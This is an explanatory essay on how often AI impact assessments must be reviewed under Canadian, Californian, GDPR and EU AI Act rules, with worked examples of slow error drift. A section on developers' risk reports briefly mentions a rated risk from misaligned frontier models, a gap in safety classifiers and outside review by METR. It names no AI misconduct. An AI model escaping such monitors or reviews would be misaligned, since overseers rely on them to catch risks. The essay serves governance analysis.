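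In 2021 the Government of Canada required departments to update an assessment only when the system's functionality or scope changed. The current rule adds scheduled reviews, which can reveal changes that nobody had recognized as changes to functionality or scope. Each department chooses its own interval. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or are at Level III or IV. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new and updated assessment for significant modifications.

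A system's score can also change between reviews because the questionnaire has been revised, even if the system itself is the same. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

### Three years and 45 days in California

California's rules apply to private businesses covered by the state's privacy law. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), requires a risk assessment before a business starts any of several activities, three of which often involve AI:

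- Using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them.
- Inferring traits such as ability or reliability from systematic observation of job applicants, students or workers.
- Using personal information to train technology for significant decisions, or for recognising faces or emotions.

The regulations define automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer whose recruiters properly review each result may therefore avoid the first trigger, but the second could still apply.

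The training trigger takes effect unusually early. A software firm has to assess the risks before it uses people's data to train a model, when the model may not yet exist. The rule applies even if the firm plans only to let others use the technology to make the decisions. The firm must later give business customers all the facts it has that they need for their own assessments.

The assessment must weigh the risks to people's privacy, including discrimination, lost economic opportunities and psychological harm, against the benefits of the processing. The business can't describe its purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services". It must record whether it will go ahead with the processing, and someone with a say in that decision must approve the assessment. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits.

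Suppose that on 1 February 2027 an employer starts using a tool that rejects some job applicants without human review. The employer must finish the assessment before that date and review it by 1 February 2030. On 1 March 2028, the vendor releases an update that makes the tool reject more older applicants. The employer must update its assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 calendar days of the "material change", which here means by 15 April. It can keep using the tool in the meantime, whereas the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment before a substantially modified system goes into use.

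A change is material if it creates a new negative impact, makes a known one more likely or more serious, or weakens a safeguard. A change can be material even if the software stays the same. Under the CPPA regulations, for example, many consumers complaining about the risks can count as a material change.

The rules took effect in January 2026. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to complete an assessment of processing that was already under way, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) confirmed in July. They normally send the state only summary information, such as how many assessments they conducted or updated, and an executive attests to it under penalty of perjury. The first filings are due by 1 April 2028. If the agency or the Attorney General asks for the assessments themselves, businesses have 30 days to submit them.

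### The GDPR's duty to review when the risk changes

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 35 gives three examples:

- Systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.
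- Large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records.
- Large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

A bank's credit-scoring tool easily fits the first. National data protection authorities also publish lists of other processing that needs an assessment.

The controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and sets out its safeguards. If the risk would remain high despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the authority before processing starts. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give advice, plus six more in complex cases.

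Article 35(11) requires the controller to check, "where necessary" and at least when the risk changes, that it is still processing the data as the assessment describes. It sets no schedule for these reviews. The risk can change even if the system does not. If researchers published a way to extract applicants' CVs from models like the one in a hiring tool, the employer would have to review its assessment. The AI Act's test for substantial modification would not apply, because nobody changed the system.

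The weakness of the GDPR's rule is that a controller won't know a review is due unless it notices that the risk has changed. California has the same problem, but a business there must still do a review within three years even if it notices nothing. Under the GDPR, a controller that never checks for changes may never face a deadline, although an authority can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 35.

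The European Commission has proposed replacing the national lists with common EU ones as part of a wider package to simplify digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating the package in April 2026. This package is separate from the AI Act amendments adopted in July.

### Small updates that add up

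Suppose the Canadian training-grant tool wrongly refuses 4% of eligible applicants when it goes live, or 200 of the 5,000 who apply each month. The department retrains the tool every month, and each new version raises the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which adds ten wrong refusals to the monthly total. No single update seems large enough to justify a new assessment.

After a year the rate is 6.4%, and the drift has caused 780 extra wrong refusals in total. After three years the rate is 11.2% and the total is 6,660. Tripling the time between reviews makes the total more than eight times as large, because later versions are worse and their extra wrong refusals add to those that have already happened.

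Real updates don't all move the rate in the same direction. If each one were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.2 points, the typical drift after 36 updates would be only about 1.2 points. Steady drift is more likely when something keeps pushing the rate in one direction, such as when the tool learns from its own past refusals.

Canada's trigger for changes in functionality or scope probably wouldn't cover this drift, so catching it would depend on the department's schedule. California's definition of a material change has no minimum size. If a private employer's hiring tool there drifted in the same way, then on a literal reading every update that made a wrong rejection slightly more likely would start another 45-day period. With monthly updates, the employer would always have at least one assessment to revise. Most businesses will probably ignore changes this small, and the agency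 may well accept that.

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that authorities must judge each update separately. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which would help catch cumulative changes that separate reviews miss. It doesn't propose an interval and wants the Commission's AI Office to weigh the extra burden first.

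Comparing every new version with the original is a cheaper safeguard, and the FDA already expects it in change plans. With a limit of one percentage point, the grant tool's sixth update would fail after about 150 extra wrong refusals. A provider that already tests each version needs only to keep the original results and the test cases. The periodic check would still help catch changes that the test doesn't measure, such as new kinds of applicant or officials who have stopped questioning the tool's answers.

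### Incidents and monitoring

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, generally within 15 days of learning about it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

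An incident doesn't by itself require a new conformity assessment, but the correction might if it counts as a substantial modification. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, its provider could need a new assessment if it replaces the model, but probably wouldn't if it only adds a warning to the instructions. Similarly, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but an incident alone doesn't require a new transparency report.

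Incident rules work best when a failure is sudden and visible. They work badly for the grant tool because every wrong refusal looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals successfully. The department would see 20 successful appeals a month at launch and 32 a year later, an increase of only one each month. Staff would see nothing unusual if they compared each month with the last, but a comparison with the launch figures would give them good reason to investigate.

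Canada's directive requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, and the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use. Unless someone decides in advance which results would prompt a reassessment, this monitoring can go on for years without anyone having to act on what it finds. The grant department, for example, could commit to a new assessment if successful appeals stayed above 26 a month for three months in a row.

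### Developers' regular risk reports

Some developers of frontier models also publish risk assessments at intervals. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, describes the 186-page report as the company's second, covering February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous content. A rule that required reassessment only when a model changed might not have covered this gap, because the fault was in a safeguard.

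METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed the part of both reports on AI speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also points out that the February report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had within about three months of the report.

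The August report also went out of date quickly. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy sets a threshold at that factor. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

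On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The same day, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. On 10 November, less than three months after the Risk Report came out, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

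Age explains only part of the gap. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was therefore too reassuring on the day it appeared. It was corrected by an outside reviewer with access to the private version, and publishing more often wouldn't have corrected it.

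Faster progress also makes any fixed interval less protective. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month gap between reports allows as much change as a year did before. Outside review helps less with this problem because it also takes time. METR's verdict on the August report came nearly four months after the July models it concerned.

Readers also have to take much of that verdict on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

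### Do the reviews happen?

The best evidence comes from Canada because departments there have to publish their assessments. In April 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* compared the 18 assessments in the public register with the hundreds of government uses a researcher had found. The government replied that the directive covers only uses with a direct impact on people or businesses, and that many uses have none. One example was the food inspection agency's use of machine learning to keep track of nature.

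The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that 18 was the right number, and a newer count doesn't settle the question either. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of over 400 systems from 42 institutions, including early research projects that don't yet need a published assessment. Dividing the number of assessments by 400 would therefore exaggerate the shortfall. It would be more useful to count only the systems that make or support decisions about people, and calculate the share that have an assessment. Scassa's *Canada's proposed AI Register* notes that departments are meant to post their assessments on the government's open data portal, "and some are". It suggests linking each system to its assessment, which would make that share easy to calculate.

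*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the immigration department produced nearly half of the published assessments. The department may use more systems that fall under the directive, or other departments may be worse at complying.

Some published assessments lead to few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a raw score of 30 on an older questionnaire for a tool used in processing claims, which put the tool in Level I. At that level, the department did not have to get a peer review or notify the people affected.

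There is much less evidence about updates. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists periodic review among the directive's challenges and risks. In 2024, the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that departments also have to approve each updated assessment, which suggests that officials weren't satisfied with how reviews worked. But nobody appears to have published how many assessments departments have updated, or how late the updates were. The 18 entries in 2024 show that departments completed the form at least once for some systems, but not what happened afterwards.

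Outsiders know even less about reviews under other laws. The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish their assessments, so outsiders can't count how many are reviewed. California's filings will help a little from 2028, but businesses will report new and updated assessments as one number, so a business that carried out ten new assessments and never revisited an old one could look the same as one that updated ten.

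### What a review costs and what it catches

Scheduled reviews need not take much of a large organisation's staff time. If each of the Canadian federal government's 400 systems needed a yearly review that took one person a week, the total would be about 16,000 hours, or roughly nine full-time staff. Many of the systems wouldn't need a yearly review. The burden is heavier for a small Californian company with one hiring tool and no compliance staff. California reduces it by letting a business cover similar activities in one assessment and reuse work it did for another law.

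A more serious objection is that scheduled reassessment can become form-filling. An official can answer 106 questions by copying last year's answers, and an executive in California attests that the company did the assessments, but not that it did them well. Still, a schedule is the only one of these rules that applies when nobody has noticed a change, and people tend not to notice slow drift.

It is better to spend less of a review on the form and more on testing. A yearly review of a high-impact system should rerun the original tests on the current version and compare the results with those from launch. A low-impact system that hasn't changed could go three years between reviews, with complaints or a failed test bringing the date forward. A review that only asks staff whether anything has changed would probably miss the grant tool's decline, because staff could honestly say each month that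 hardly anything had changed.
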